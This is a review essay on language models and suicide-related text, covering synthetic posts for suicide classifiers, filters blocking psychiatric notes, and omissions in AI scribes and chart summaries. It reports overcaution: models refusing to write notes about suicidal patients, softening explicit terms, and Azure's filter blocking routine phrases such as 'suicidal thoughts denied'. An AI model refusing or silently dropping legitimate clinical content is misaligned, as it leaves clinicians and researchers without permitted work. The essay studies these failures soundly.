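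In HeadRoom, the model wrote about police brutality, racism and fear of deportation often enough for each to form a topic, so it did not avoid everything distressing. The prompts named the character's race, which probably led the model to these subjects, but included nothing comparable that would suggest suicide. The absence of suicide therefore does not necessarily reflect a restriction aimed specifically at self-harm.

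A researcher could check whether the model simply kept to typical worries by counting mentions of other subjects as grave as suicide, such as the death of a child or a terminal illness. These would need to be subjects that the prompts do not suggest and that OpenAI had no reason to restrict. The check would require access to both collections, but not running a model.

OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, four months before the paper appeared, so researchers can no longer experiment with the model, for example by adding a question about suicidal thoughts to the prompts. The company recommended replacing it with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* describes as "trained similarly to text-davinci-003".

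For a while, researchers could have run the HeadRoom prompts on both this replacement and davinci-002, a base model that OpenAI offered at the same time. If davinci-002 had mentioned suicide and the replacement had not, that would have suggested that the later training was the cause, although the two models may differ in other ways and training to follow instructions can also keep a model's answers closer to the question. OpenAI scheduled both models for shutdown on 28 September 2026. Without such a test, the wording of the prompts explains the absence of suicide from HeadRoom's posts at least as well as a restriction does.

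### Related findings from later models

GPT-4 may also miss suicidal thoughts when it assesses people for depression. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (2024) compared how the model connects symptoms with the connections in people's own questionnaire answers. It reports that GPT-4 matched the questionnaires closely on major symptoms but "notably downplayed the link with suicidal ideation". The discrepancy shrank when the text explicitly mentioned suicidal ideation, so GPT-4 seems not to infer it readily from other symptoms.

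A model with the same tendency might seldom mention suicide when a prompt mentions only depression, even if it writes about suicide readily once someone else raises it. However, the study concerns reading, and writing may work differently. The study also does not establish the source of GPT-4's caution, which could be safety training or a sensible habit of not diagnosing people without evidence.

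Other models appear to leave out severe distress more generally. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) compared posts from disability forums on Reddit with posts about disability written by three language models. One model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, showed signs of moderate depression in 4.17% of its posts and signs of severe depression in none. About 26% of the Reddit posts had signs of moderate depression, and another 20% had signs of severe depression. Words such as "grateful", "proud" and "joy" were typical of the models' posts.

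Some of this difference may come from the choice of forum, since people often post when something has gone wrong. HeadRoom also differs because its prompts asked for depressed characters, and GPT-3 produced them. But a model that leans towards hopeful writing could also tone down the worst of their despair, which would keep suicide out of the posts even without a rule about it.

Newer models can still simulate believable individuals without producing a believable population. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 simulate psychiatric patients from 120 demographic groups. Each group was described in two versions of the prompt, one worded like a clinician's patient entry and the other like a person's self-description. Keough scored the 28,800 responses and compared them with depression scores from a large US health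 survey.

The simulated patients were convincing individually. A diagnosis of major depression requires either low mood or loss of interest, and only 2.68% of the simulated patients with elevated scores had neither symptom, compared with the 10.4% expected by chance. But two of the models understated the real gaps in depression between Black and White Americans and between Hispanic and White Americans, and the other two flattened or reversed them.

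HeadRoom's posts could likewise pass inspection one at a time, and Keough's design is much better suited to finding errors across a population. But a model whose patients were never suicidal could still get a perfect score, because Keough used the PHQ-8, an eight-question version of a common depression questionnaire that leaves out the ninth question, about thoughts of death and self-harm.

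## Suicide-related text generated on request, and the classifiers trained on it

Language models will often write about suicide when a researcher asks them to. In *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*, Ghanadian (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, write hundreds of suicide-related posts, and the paper mentions no refusals. Ghanadian used these posts to cover several known risk factors for suicide, such as dementia and the death of a loved one, that seemed to be missing from human-written posts from Reddit.

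The text was generated to train a *classifier*, a program that sorts posts into suicidal and non-suicidal. This is a common use of language models in suicide research. *Applications of Large Language Models in the Field of Suicide Prevention* (Holmes, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 studies and found that 33 focused on identifying suicide risk. Social media was the most common source of training text. Synthetic data appeals to these researchers because clinical records are private and because suicide is rare, a reason given in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025).

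### Finding the topics missing from human posts

Ghanadian started with three collections of Reddit posts. The training collection, from the University of Maryland, has 490 cases, each combining all of one user's posts. Its makers rated each user's suicide risk on a four-point scale, and Ghanadian counted moderate and high risk as suicidal. The second collection covers 500 users, and the third has 2,052 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a forum about suicidal thoughts.

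An unguided topic model found 13 topics in these collections. Ghanadian then searched the psychology literature, narrowed 1,042 articles to 51 and listed 23 risk factors, many of which were missing from the topics. Ghanadian notes that only this comparison revealed the gaps. The literature therefore served the same purpose as a reference corpus does when the text being checked comes from a model.

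Unguided topic models tend to miss rare subjects, so Ghanadian next used *guided* topic modelling, giving the program a few seed words for each risk factor, such as "Alzheimer" for dementia. The program converts each seed list and each post into a vector and measures how similar they are. It gives each post the label of the most similar seed list, unless the post is closer to the average of all the posts. It then uses these labels to help group the posts and gives the seed words extra weight.

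Even with this help, seven of the 23 risk factors had no posts in any of the three collections: schizophrenia, dementia, stigma against sexual minorities, immigration, the death of loved ones, anger and perfectionism. Racism appeared in only one collection, with 36 posts.

These zeros are hard to take literally, because some of the people who wrote the more than 2,000 posts on a suicide forum must have written in anger or grief. The only seed words for anger were "outrage" and "annoyed", and a post by someone whose father had just died could easily resemble the seed words for depression more than those for bereavement. The program assigned 806 of the SuicideWatch posts to depression. Some of the missing subjects are probably rare rather than absent, and searching the posts for phrases such as "my dad died" would help to show which.

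To fill the gaps, Ghanadian added five more risk factors to a synthetic dataset from an earlier study by prompting GPT-3.5 Turbo for suicidal and non-suicidal examples. Two expert annotators checked the labels and changed about 10% of them. The guided topic model detected all 23 risk factors in the resulting 908 posts, with 39 posts about dementia and 41 about stigma against sexual minorities.

The generated posts are spread far more evenly across topics than real writing is. Twice as many are about dementia as about family problems, whereas the Maryland collection has 55 cases about family problems and none about dementia. An even spread is reasonable if the purpose is to give a classifier enough examples of every topic, but it would badly mislead anyone who used the posts to study what suicidal people write about.

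GPT-3.5 Turbo evidently had no general block on writing about suicide. But a different model generated HeadRoom, so this doesn't establish why its posts never mention suicide.

### What the added posts did for the classifier

According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026), gaps in the training text may lead a classifier to treat an over-represented subject as a sufficient sign of suicidal thoughts and to react too weakly to subjects that rarely appear in that text. If nearly every suicidal post in the training set mentions depression, the classifier might flag anyone who mentions depression and miss a suicidal man who writes only about his coming deportation.

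To test whether the synthetic posts helped, Ghanadian trained ALBERT, a small language model, once on the synthetic posts alone and once on those posts mixed with 30% of the Maryland cases. The baseline was a version of ALBERT from an earlier study, trained on the Maryland data alone.

The main measure was the *F1 score*, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are true:

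F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of true cases found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of true cases missed. F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier, and it is low if either precision or recall is low.

| Training text | F1, real test | Accuracy, real test | F1, synthetic test | Accuracy, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
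| Synthetic posts | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Mixture | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The rise from 0.87 to 0.91 is the more valuable result because it concerns posts by real people, but it is fragile. The real test set had only 98 cases, 20% of the 490, and accuracy rose by just one percentage point, or about one more correct answer.

F1 rises by four points while accuracy hardly changes, which is odd. If both F1 scores refer to the suicidal class and the same 98 cases, only one set of counts fits the rounded figures. The baseline would have missed 13 of 58 suicidal cases and raised no false alarms, while the new classifier would have found all 58 and raised 12 false alarms. Many clinicians would welcome that tradeoff in a screening tool. But such a complete reversal is suspicious. The baseline's F1 may instead be an average over both classes, in which case part of the improvement would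 come from the change of formula.

The test on the Maryland collection also can't show whether filling the gaps helped. Ghanadian counted no cases about dementia, racism or immigration in the collection, so the test wouldn't detect even a large improvement in recognising them. The measured improvement may simply come from having more training examples. Adding the same number of synthetic posts about common subjects would test this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

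The synthetic test does cover the missing subjects, and F1 on it rose from 0.70 to 0.90. This larger gain is weaker evidence, because language models wrote the test posts too. The classifier trained only on synthetic posts had already reached 0.86, so most of the gain came with exposure to synthetic writing. The baseline may have scored lower because the subjects were unfamiliar or because the prose was, and we can't tell which from the score. The synthetic prose was certainly more uniform. Ghanadian measured how varied the vocabulary of each post was, and the standard deviation across posts was 0.05 in the synthetic set, compared with 0.17 to 0.75 in the three human collections.

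The 2026 follow-up has a similar weakness. Ghanadian and colleagues analyzed the classifiers with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They averaged the features activated by each topic's posts and those activated by ordinary Reddit posts, then measured the cosine distance between the two averages. With the added synthetic posts, the distance rose from 0.024 to 0.239 for racism and from 0.015 to 0.199 for immigration.

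The researchers conclude that the classifier represents these risk factors more distinctly. But the topic posts were synthetic and the ordinary ones were human, so part of the distance could come from differences between a chatbot's prose and a Reddit user's. Subject matter clearly plays some part, because distances in the new classifier ranged from 0.125 for education to 0.824 for unemployment. Testing the classifier on even a small set of human posts about racism would show how much of the distance comes from subject matter.

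### Softened wording and refusals

Other researchers have had more trouble getting models to write about suicide. In *SynSym*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write short first-person statements of 14 symptoms of depression. They report that language models asked for direct statements often avoided explicit terms for suicidal thoughts, self-harm and loss of libido, and used vaguer phrases such as "I wish to disappear". They warn that a detector trained on such text will be worse at recognising high-risk posts.

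The model silently omits the subject when it returns a statement labelled "suicidal ideation" that never mentions suicide. Kang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but safety training is a plausible one, since companies restrict both sexual problems and suicide, which otherwise have little in common. A preference for typical wording would not obviously affect these two subjects in particular.

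The researchers got around the problem by changing the request. They asked for half of the statements in a clinical style with medical terms and the other half in the direct, informal style of social media. In their prompt for posts with several symptoms, they also explained that the text would help detect symptoms in real people, and told the model not to avoid intense expressions because doing so could cause a detector to miss important signs. The final dataset has 18,254 statements, of which 2,012 express suicidal ideas.

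It is less clear how much the softening would have harmed a classifier. When Kang and colleagues removed the two-style requirement, after removing two other steps, the average F1 fell by only 0.004 to 0.008 on three real datasets. This average covers all the symptoms, so it could hide a larger loss for suicidal thoughts. The researchers had also trained these classifiers further on real posts, which may have made up for whatever the synthetic text lacked.

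For *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) used two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, to generate mental-health records (assessments, letters, referrals and care plans) for 12,960 invented patients. One patient in five had suicidal ideation listed as a risk. To prevent refusals, the researchers told the models in a system message that they were psychiatrists and should assess even "perceived dangerous activities" accurately. The models still occasionally refused to write a note when the case mentioned suicidal ideation.

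The refusals almost certainly came from the models' training, since Sharoff and colleagues appear to have run the models on their own equipment, without a provider's content filter. In most cases the cause is harder to identify. They don't report how many refusals there were, but each model has exactly 12,960 texts of each type, one per patient, which suggests that the refusals are still in the files. Anyone who trains a program on this corpus should look for them first; otherwise the program will learn from "notes" in which a model declines to write about a suicidal patient.

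Even so, the corpus mentions suicide often. The word "suicidal" appears 164,780 times in Llama's 51,840 texts, or about three times per text, although most of the invented patients had no suicidal ideation. Real records may mention it just as often, because clinicians routinely note when a patient has none. Sharoff and colleagues generated synthetic records because they had no real ones, so they could not compare the two. Instead, Baker, a professor of mental health nursing, examined a sample. He found the language broadly realistic but noted explanations that belong in a textbook, vague references to "antipsychotics", and care plans that reflected the clinician's view more than the patient's.

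### Explicit accounts and indirect patients

A model that writes freely about suicide may still not write as suicidal people do. In *High-accuracy prediction of mental health scores from English BERT embeddings*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2026) had Gemini 2.5 write 351 first-person accounts of depression, each with a questionnaire score and a yes-or-no label for suicidal ideation. They trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the text. The best had a mean squared error of 0.01, which for yes-or-no answers means about one mistake in a hundred.

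All of the test accounts were synthetic too. The researchers warn that synthetic accounts tend to be coherent, well organised and explicit about symptoms, while real patients are often indirect or deny their symptoms, especially suicidal thoughts. The model may also reuse certain phrases or a fixed order of topics, and a classifier can learn these instead of anything about suicide. The researchers present no evidence that their classifiers would work on real patients.

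In one published sample account, a patient with suicidal ideation mentions dark thoughts about "not wanting to be here" and says they then try to reach out or distract themselves. The wording is fairly indirect, so not every account is blunt. Safe-messaging guidelines recommend mentioning coping, but a single example can't show whether Gemini did so habitually.

Researchers can ask a model to write indirectly. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, had GPT-4o Mini write journal entries for imaginary patients, randomly varying the entries' directness, length, readability and use of profanity. Two clinicians read 500 entries and both judged 295 "passably human". A member of the team then picked 125 of these for the test.

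Five other clinicians rated the risk in each entry, and their consensus was that 50 of the 125 called for intervention. A combination of five GPT models found 47 of these 50, a recall of 94%. On the 21 entries the clinicians felt most confident about, the models matched every decision on whether to intervene. On the 42 they felt least confident about, the models matched 83% of the decisions, and the clinicians barely agreed with each other on the level of risk.

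Performance therefore depended on the share of ambiguous entries, which the researchers determined through their settings and selection. Holley and colleagues acknowledge that their entries may not capture the ambiguity of real journals. Real patients could easily write a larger share of ambiguous entries, in which case 94% would be too optimistic.

*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes DeepSuiMind, a dataset of posts written by language models that express suicidal thoughts only implicitly, following frameworks from cognitive psychology. Models can therefore produce hints as well as direct statements, but a researcher still has to decide what a realistic hint looks like and how common hints should be. Both decisions require knowledge of real disclosures.

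Synthetic counselling conversations also portray people in distress as too forthcoming. According to *CounselTraj* (2026), synthetic clients reveal a great deal at the start, rarely give short replies and cooperate too readily, a problem that also affects simulated patients in clinical training. The same pattern appeared in a dataset that keeps real counsellors' words but uses a language model to rewrite the clients' words for privacy, which suggests that the model is responsible.

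*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten collections of counselling dialogues and found a narrower emotional range in the synthetic ones. The most common labels for synthetic patients' messages were self-doubt, fear and anxiety. For real people chatting with trained peer supporters, the most common label was neutral, at 17%, followed by gratitude and hope. People in trouble evidently write many unremarkable messages, and a classifier trained mostly on expressions of distress may handle them poorly.

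This excess of clarity probably comes from how researchers build training sets, not from safety restrictions. They need text that matches its label, and they often discard whatever doesn't. Kang and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid metaphors and removed statements that scored 2 or lower out of 5 for how well they expressed the symptom. A score of 2 meant the statement somewhat suggested the symptom but was unclear, which is true of many real posts. Two psychiatrists then gave a sample of the remaining statements average ratings of 4.99 and 5.00 out of 5. By contrast, when a mental health professional relabelled part of a real Reddit dataset, agreement with the original labels was close to chance (a kappa of 0.09).

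Researchers who wanted an explicit statement about suicide counted "I wish to disappear" as a failure, but a suicidal person might well write exactly that. Better prompts won't remove this tension, because forcing the model to be explicit compensates for its caution but may also remove the indirect language that a detector most needs to learn.

### How an explicit test set overstates recall

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 100 people in a real test set have suicidal thoughts, and that 60 of them say so explicitly while 40 only hint at it. A classifier finds 95% of the explicit cases and 50% of the indirect ones. Its recall is

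0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 50% = 57% + 20% = 77%.

If the developers test the same classifier on only explicit synthetic posts, they will report a recall of 95%. They will expect it to miss five people in a hundred, but it will miss 23, including 20 who only hinted at suicide.

Generating more synthetic posts would make the 95% estimate more precise but would not reveal the problem, because the new posts would also be explicit. The developers could correct the figure if they knew what share of real cases are indirect and how well the classifier handles them, but they would need real text to find out either.

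Recall is even lower when some people deny their suicidal thoughts. If the test set included ten more people who were suicidal but wrote that they were fine, and the classifier missed them all, its recall would be 77 out of 110, or 70%. No classifier can be expected to detect suicidal thoughts that the text doesn't reveal, but a developer who reports 95% may lead a clinic to believe that it can.

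The example also assumes an already trained classifier. A classifier trained only on explicit posts might find fewer than half of the indirect cases.

### Training on synthetic text and testing on real text

The obvious remedy is to test classifiers on text by real people, even when they were trained on synthetic text. Kang and colleagues did this with three datasets from Reddit and Twitter. The table compares a classifier trained only on their synthetic statements with one trained on real posts from the same dataset as the test posts. The scores are *macro* F1, which counts each symptom equally, however common it is.

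| Real test set | Style of the posts | Trained on real posts | Trained on synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsySym | Direct, clinical | 0.811 | 0.778 |
| PRIMATE | Long personal stories | 0.643 | 0.557 |
| D2S | Short, often figurative | 0.603 | 0.518 |

The synthetic text came closest to the real text on PsySym, whose posts also describe symptoms directly. The synthetic data excluded figurative language such as "My mind is quite literally killing me", a D2S post about suicidal thoughts, so the researchers had a language model rewrite the D2S posts in clearer, more clinical terms before this test. The D2S score therefore overstates how well a tool would do on social media, where it would scan posts in their original wording.

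Synthetic text is still useful for training classifiers. A classifier trained on one of the three real datasets usually did badly on the other two, and one trained on synthetic text did better on each dataset than those trained on a different real one. This comparison is unfair for D2S, because only the classifier trained on synthetic text was given the rewritten posts, but the difference on PsySym was large (0.778 against 0.440 for the best of the others). Training first on synthetic statements and then on real posts gave the highest F1 on all three datasets. These scores are averages and don't show how well the classifiers found suicidal thoughts in particular.

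Results on patients' records are less encouraging. *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes* reports on classifiers trained on synthetic text and tested on real notes from first interviews. The best classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.53 for detecting suicidal behaviour, compared with 0.29 for clinicians who read the same kind of brief note. The researchers caution that the real sample was small and that they ran no significance tests. The score of 0.53 may also be little better than that of a program that never flags anyone. When true cases are very rare, such a program gets nearly 1 for the non-suicidal class and 0 for the suicidal one, which averages to almost 0.5.

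Mitra, Druhl and colleagues (2026) studied another sensitive subject in *Large Language Model–Generated Synthetic Data for Parole and Probation Detection*. They trained a classifier on synthetic text alone and validated it on real notes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Negation was distributed differently in the two kinds of text. That difference could matter even more for suicide, because clinicians so often write that a patient "denies suicidal ideation". A classifier trained on too few such sentences may flag the patient anyway, and one that always treats a denial as true will miss the patients whose denials are untrue.

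## Psychiatric notes blocked or shortened by AI documentation tools

A routine statement that a patient denies suicidal thoughts may be enough to stop a documentation tool from working. In *Azure OpenAI*, a November post on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) described a dictation tool that already worked well for other doctors. When its developers extended it to psychologists and psychiatrists, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service blocked text such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied" and "no self-injury intentions". Müller had already adjusted the filters and requested an exemption for self-harm, and expected to have to switch providers if nothing changed.

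A moderator whom the forum labels as Microsoft external staff replied the same day, agreeing that the phrases were medically necessary and harmless. The moderator said the filters are deliberately conservative about self-harm and can mistake a clinical assessment for an expression of intent, and suggested workarounds including labelling each note as clinical and sending the model only "redacted or clinician-approved sections".

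Redaction would stop the error messages, but readers might no longer be able to tell that something is missing. If someone removes the sentence about suicide before the transcript reaches the model, the model will write a fluent note without it, and a doctor who later reads that note may assume that nobody asked about suicide.

This is one developer's account, and the thread doesn't show whether the problem was solved. Müller quotes no error code, so the model itself may have refused some of the text, as may have happened with Mujtaba's appointment-booking tool. But another developer reported a similar problem a month later. *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case* (Elhanafy, 2025) describes a tool that turns doctor-patient conversations into structured notes. Some runs ended as "incomplete" when a patient's words triggered the filter, even with self-harm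 blocking at its lowest level.

### How Azure's filter classifies a note

Azure's filter rates text as safe, low, medium or high severity in each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and by default blocks text rated medium or higher. It checks both the prompt and the answer, so it can block a psychiatric note when the transcript goes in or when the finished note comes out. The filter does not apply to speech recognition with Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, so a clinic that uses Whisper should still have the raw transcript if the note is blocked.

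Microsoft's severity definitions are ambiguous for much psychiatric writing. Microsoft rates terms used in a medical context as safe. It rates personal experiences related to self-harm, "including seeking professional help", as low severity, and "fantasies, desire, wishes or personal experiences about self-harm/suicide" as medium. A note about a patient who told a psychiatrist about wanting to die arguably fits all three levels.

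"Suicidal thoughts denied" describes no wish or experience, so blocking it looks like a classifier mistake. "Patient reports past suicidal ideation", another phrase on Müller's list, could reasonably count as medium under Microsoft's rules. The classifiers may make more mistakes in some languages than in others, because Microsoft trained and tested them on only eight, including English and German.

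What the developer receives depends on when the filter acts, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*:

| Event | What the developer receives |
|---|---|
| The filter blocks the transcript | An HTTP 400 error and no note |
| The filter blocks the finished note | The finish reason "content_filter", usually with no text |
| The filter blocks a note that the service is sending piece by piece | The beginning of the note, then the finish reason "content_filter" |
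| The filter is down or too slow | A complete, unfiltered note, with an error message in the filter results |

The third case is the most dangerous for a medical record. If a note ends with the risk assessment, the filter may cut it off where the psychiatrist's remarks about suicide begin. A program that saves the text without checking the finish reason will store a note that looks short but complete. In the fourth case, the service can accept a note one day and block the same note the next, which makes the problem harder to reproduce.

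### Who can get an exemption

Any customer can set the filter to block text from low, medium or high severity upwards, separately for prompts and answers. Even the loosest of these settings blocks high-severity text, a level meant for content such as instructions for suicide. A detailed description of how a patient attempted suicide could conceivably resemble such instructions.

Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists two further settings, which require approval. One turns the filter off, and the other, "annotate only", reports the classifiers' ratings without blocking anything. "Annotate only" seems well suited to a clinic, because a high rating could prompt a doctor to review the note.

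However, only "managed" customers could apply for either setting, and as of December 2025 Microsoft said that customers could not become managed. By June 2026, Microsoft said the option was open to customers and partners that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible programme. A large hospital group might qualify, but a small company that sells software to hospitals could find it harder. Microsoft also rejects some applications. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, a forum user called nonplasmic (2025) reported a rejection in January 2025, though the post mentions no clinical use.

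The moderator who answered Müller listed what Microsoft typically looks for in clinical cases, including verified clinician logins, audit logs, patient consent and a signed agreement on handling health data. These conditions are sensible for processing psychiatric records, but they have little to do with whether the classifier can recognise a denial.

### Three notes that dropped out of a study

Researchers who analyse medical records through Azure can lose notes in the same way. Huang, Socrates and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, tested whether GPT-4 could tell from emergency-department notes that a patient had been in jail or prison. Azure's content filter prevented a usable answer for three of the 200 notes in their test set. The researchers left these three out of GPT-4's results rather than delete the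 passages that triggered the filter and try again, because those passages might have been important for judging whether the patient had been incarcerated.

Losing the three blocked notes made little difference here. GPT-4 found every case of incarceration among the notes it processed, a recall of 100%. The published scores imply that roughly 110 of the 200 notes recorded incarceration. If all three blocked notes were among those 110 and we count each as a miss, recall falls to about 97%.

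The study was not about suicide, and Huang and colleagues list the filter's categories but don't say which one each note triggered. The notes came from emergency departments and all contained words such as "jail" or "handcuffs", so violence is as plausible a trigger as self-harm. In a collection of psychiatric admissions, the filter could block far more than 1.5% of notes.

Other researchers have sent many more notes through Azure with no obvious loss. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rate psychiatric symptoms in notes from annual check-ups. The researchers selected 5,076 notes and matched three others to each, for an expected total of 20,304, and analysed 20,302. They may have had an exemption, or the notes may have contained little to block. Only 5% of the patients scored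 10 or more on a common depression questionnaire, the usual threshold for moderate depression.

### How blocking distorts the remaining notes

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 psychiatric notes, and 20% of them mention self-harm. A filter blocks 30% of the notes that mention it and 1% of the others.

| | Mention self-harm | Don't mention it | Total | Share that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
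| All notes | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Blocked | 60 | 8 | 68 | 88% |
| Processed | 140 | 792 | 932 | 15% |

A researcher who analyses only the processed notes will conclude that 15% of them mention self-harm. In general, if the true share is *p*, and the filter blocks a fraction *b* of the notes that mention the subject and a fraction *c* of the rest, the share among the processed notes is

*p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

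If *b* and *c* are equal, the result is *p*. A network fault that lost 6.8% of the notes at random would therefore leave the share at about 20%. The filter also loses 6.8% of the notes, but nearly nine in ten of those mention self-harm, so a paper that reported only the percentage lost in its methods section would make the loss look harmless. Statisticians distinguish data that are missing at random from data whose chance of being missing depends on what is being studied, and the blocked notes are clearly the second kind.

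The effect on a detection tool can be worse. Suppose a model processes 140 notes that record self-harm and flags 126 of them. Its developers report a recall of 90%. But the hospital has 200 such notes, including 60 that the model didn't process, so it has flagged only 63% of them.

If the researcher knows the blocking rates, weighting can repair the overall count. When 70% of the notes that mention self-harm are processed, each one counts as 1/0.7 notes, so 140 processed notes yield the original 200. But weighting assumes that the blocked notes resemble the processed ones, which is unlikely if the filter is based on severity. Suppose 40 of the 200 notes describe a suicide attempt, and the filter blocks 30 of those and 30 of the other 160. Attempts then make up 10 of the 140 processed notes, or 7% instead of 20%. Weighting all 140 equally leaves that figure at 7%.

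### What to log and report

Researchers who work with existing records have a great advantage over those who generate synthetic posts, because the original note is still on file when the model's answer is missing. In the example, someone could read all 68 blocked notes in a day or two. A model that runs on the hospital's own computers, without Azure's filter, could also process them, though such a model can still refuse a text itself. In *Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models* (Wiest et al.), models chosen to protect patients' privacy did well at finding references to suicidality in psychiatric admission notes.

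Either remedy requires a record of which notes failed and why. A program should save each note's identifier, the HTTP status, the finish reason, any message that the filter did not run, the date, the model version and the filter settings. According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, the service can also return the severity in each category and whether it filtered the text, even for severity levels that the customer has set it not to block. A researcher could therefore process a sample of notes on the loosest setting and count those rated medium to find how many more the default setting would have blocked.

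The published paper should give the number of blocked notes in each category and compare these notes with the rest on facts that don't depend on the model, such as diagnosis, age and ward. If nobody can review the blocked notes, the researcher can still report a useful range by assuming first that none of them mention self-harm and then that all of them do. In the example, 140 of the 1,000 notes definitely mention self-harm and 68 were blocked, so the true share is between 14.0% and 20.8%.

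These steps fit the advice in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on mental health notes. It recommends that developers define how their systems can fail, as well as the inputs, outputs and validation rules. But an error log won't catch an omission if the model returns a note that looks complete.

### Omissions in AI-written notes and summaries

Two kinds of tool can leave a subject out of a medical record without warning. An *AI scribe* listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and a *chart summary* tool condenses existing notes. Doctors and researchers often find omissions with both.

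*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which ten physicians at a California health system used a GPT-4 tool that summarised patients' charts. They wrote comments on 147 summaries. Forty-six comments concerned missing information, and five concerned invented or wrong information. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it covered mentioned this. The true imbalance may be even larger, because a doctor can see a false statement on the page but has to know the chart to notice an omission.

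Published rates of omission vary enormously. Kahl and colleagues cite one study in which 47% of emergency-department summaries left out something clinically relevant, and another with an omission rate of 3.45%. The unit of counting may explain much of the difference. If a model drops each sentence of a note with a probability of 3.45%, independently of the others, the chance that it drops at least one of 20 sentences is

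1 − (1 − 0.0345)^20 ≈ 50%.

A rate that sounds negligible per sentence can therefore mean that half of all summaries lack something, though not necessarily something important.

*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six AI scribes for primary care and also found deleted words or omissions in all of them. But doctors who write their own notes leave things out too. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors rated 18 pairs of scribe and clinician notes, each pair from the same appointment. The scribe's notes averaged 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness and the clinicians' 3.94, although the clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate.

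The largest comparison on mental health, by Castro and colleagues, also favoured AI scribes, whose draft notes contained more psychiatric symptoms than notes by human scribes or by doctors working alone. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average score for negative emotions such as fear and sadness was 2.05 with an AI scribe, 1.79 with a human scribe and 1.57 without a scribe. GPT-4o assigned these scores from the text of the notes. The AI-drafted notes were over 70% longer than those doctors wrote alone, which gave them more room to mention symptoms.

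This counts against the idea that scribes generally suppress psychiatric subjects, but the researchers did not measure suicidal thoughts separately. Fuller notes did not lead to more treatment. A depression diagnosis, antidepressant prescription or mental health referral followed 14% of visits with an AI scribe and 17% of visits without any scribe. The researchers suggest that automation may make doctors less active, though differences between the doctors or patients could also explain the gap.

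A scribe can make some gaps in an assessment visible. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), eight psychiatrists in Dubai tried a scribe in consultations with actors. Its template listed the standard parts of an assessment and marked any the psychiatrist had skipped as "not done". The psychiatrists liked this, and the paper singles out risk assessment as an area where it could be valuable. A note marked "suicide risk: not done" is safer than one that omits the subject, because the next reader knows to ask.

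The same scribe could also hide gaps in an interview. One psychiatrist asked a patient about hearing voices, and the note recorded that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist considered this a good translation, but the researchers warn that such wording may imply that a question was asked when it wasn't. If a scribe wrote "denied suicidal ideation" after a conversation that never mentioned suicide, the note would be worse than one that left the subject out, because it would discourage the next doctor from asking.

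### Checking a summary against its source

The most careful way to check a summary for omissions is to have clinicians compare it with its source. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote 63 notes from a German outpatient service in plain, empathetic language for patients. Three psychiatrists compared the versions and found no omissions, but they found 134 other errors in a subset of 20 notes, most often speculation that the original did not support.

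The researchers attribute the lack of omissions partly to their prompt, which they say emphasised preserving all the original content. But the prompt printed in the paper only tells the model not to add unstated information and to keep the original wording of assessments where possible. The task itself is probably a better explanation, because the model was rewriting notes that averaged only 88 words, not summarising them. The researchers also excluded inpatient and emergency notes, where suicide is likely to come up more often.

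The result also depends on what counts as an omission. The model changed "No suicidality" to say that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". Suicidality also covers intentions and behaviour, so the new version left out two of the three things the psychiatrist had ruled out. The researchers classed this as a misinterpretation rather than an omission.

In another note, a patient no longer felt an urge to punish themselves and had stopped taking paracetamol, which they had used to harm themselves. The rewritten note mentioned both facts but put them in separate sentences, so the paracetamol looked like ordinary medication and the self-harm was much harder to see. Judgments like these are difficult, and agreement among the three psychiatrists was below the level researchers usually recommend (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is perfect).

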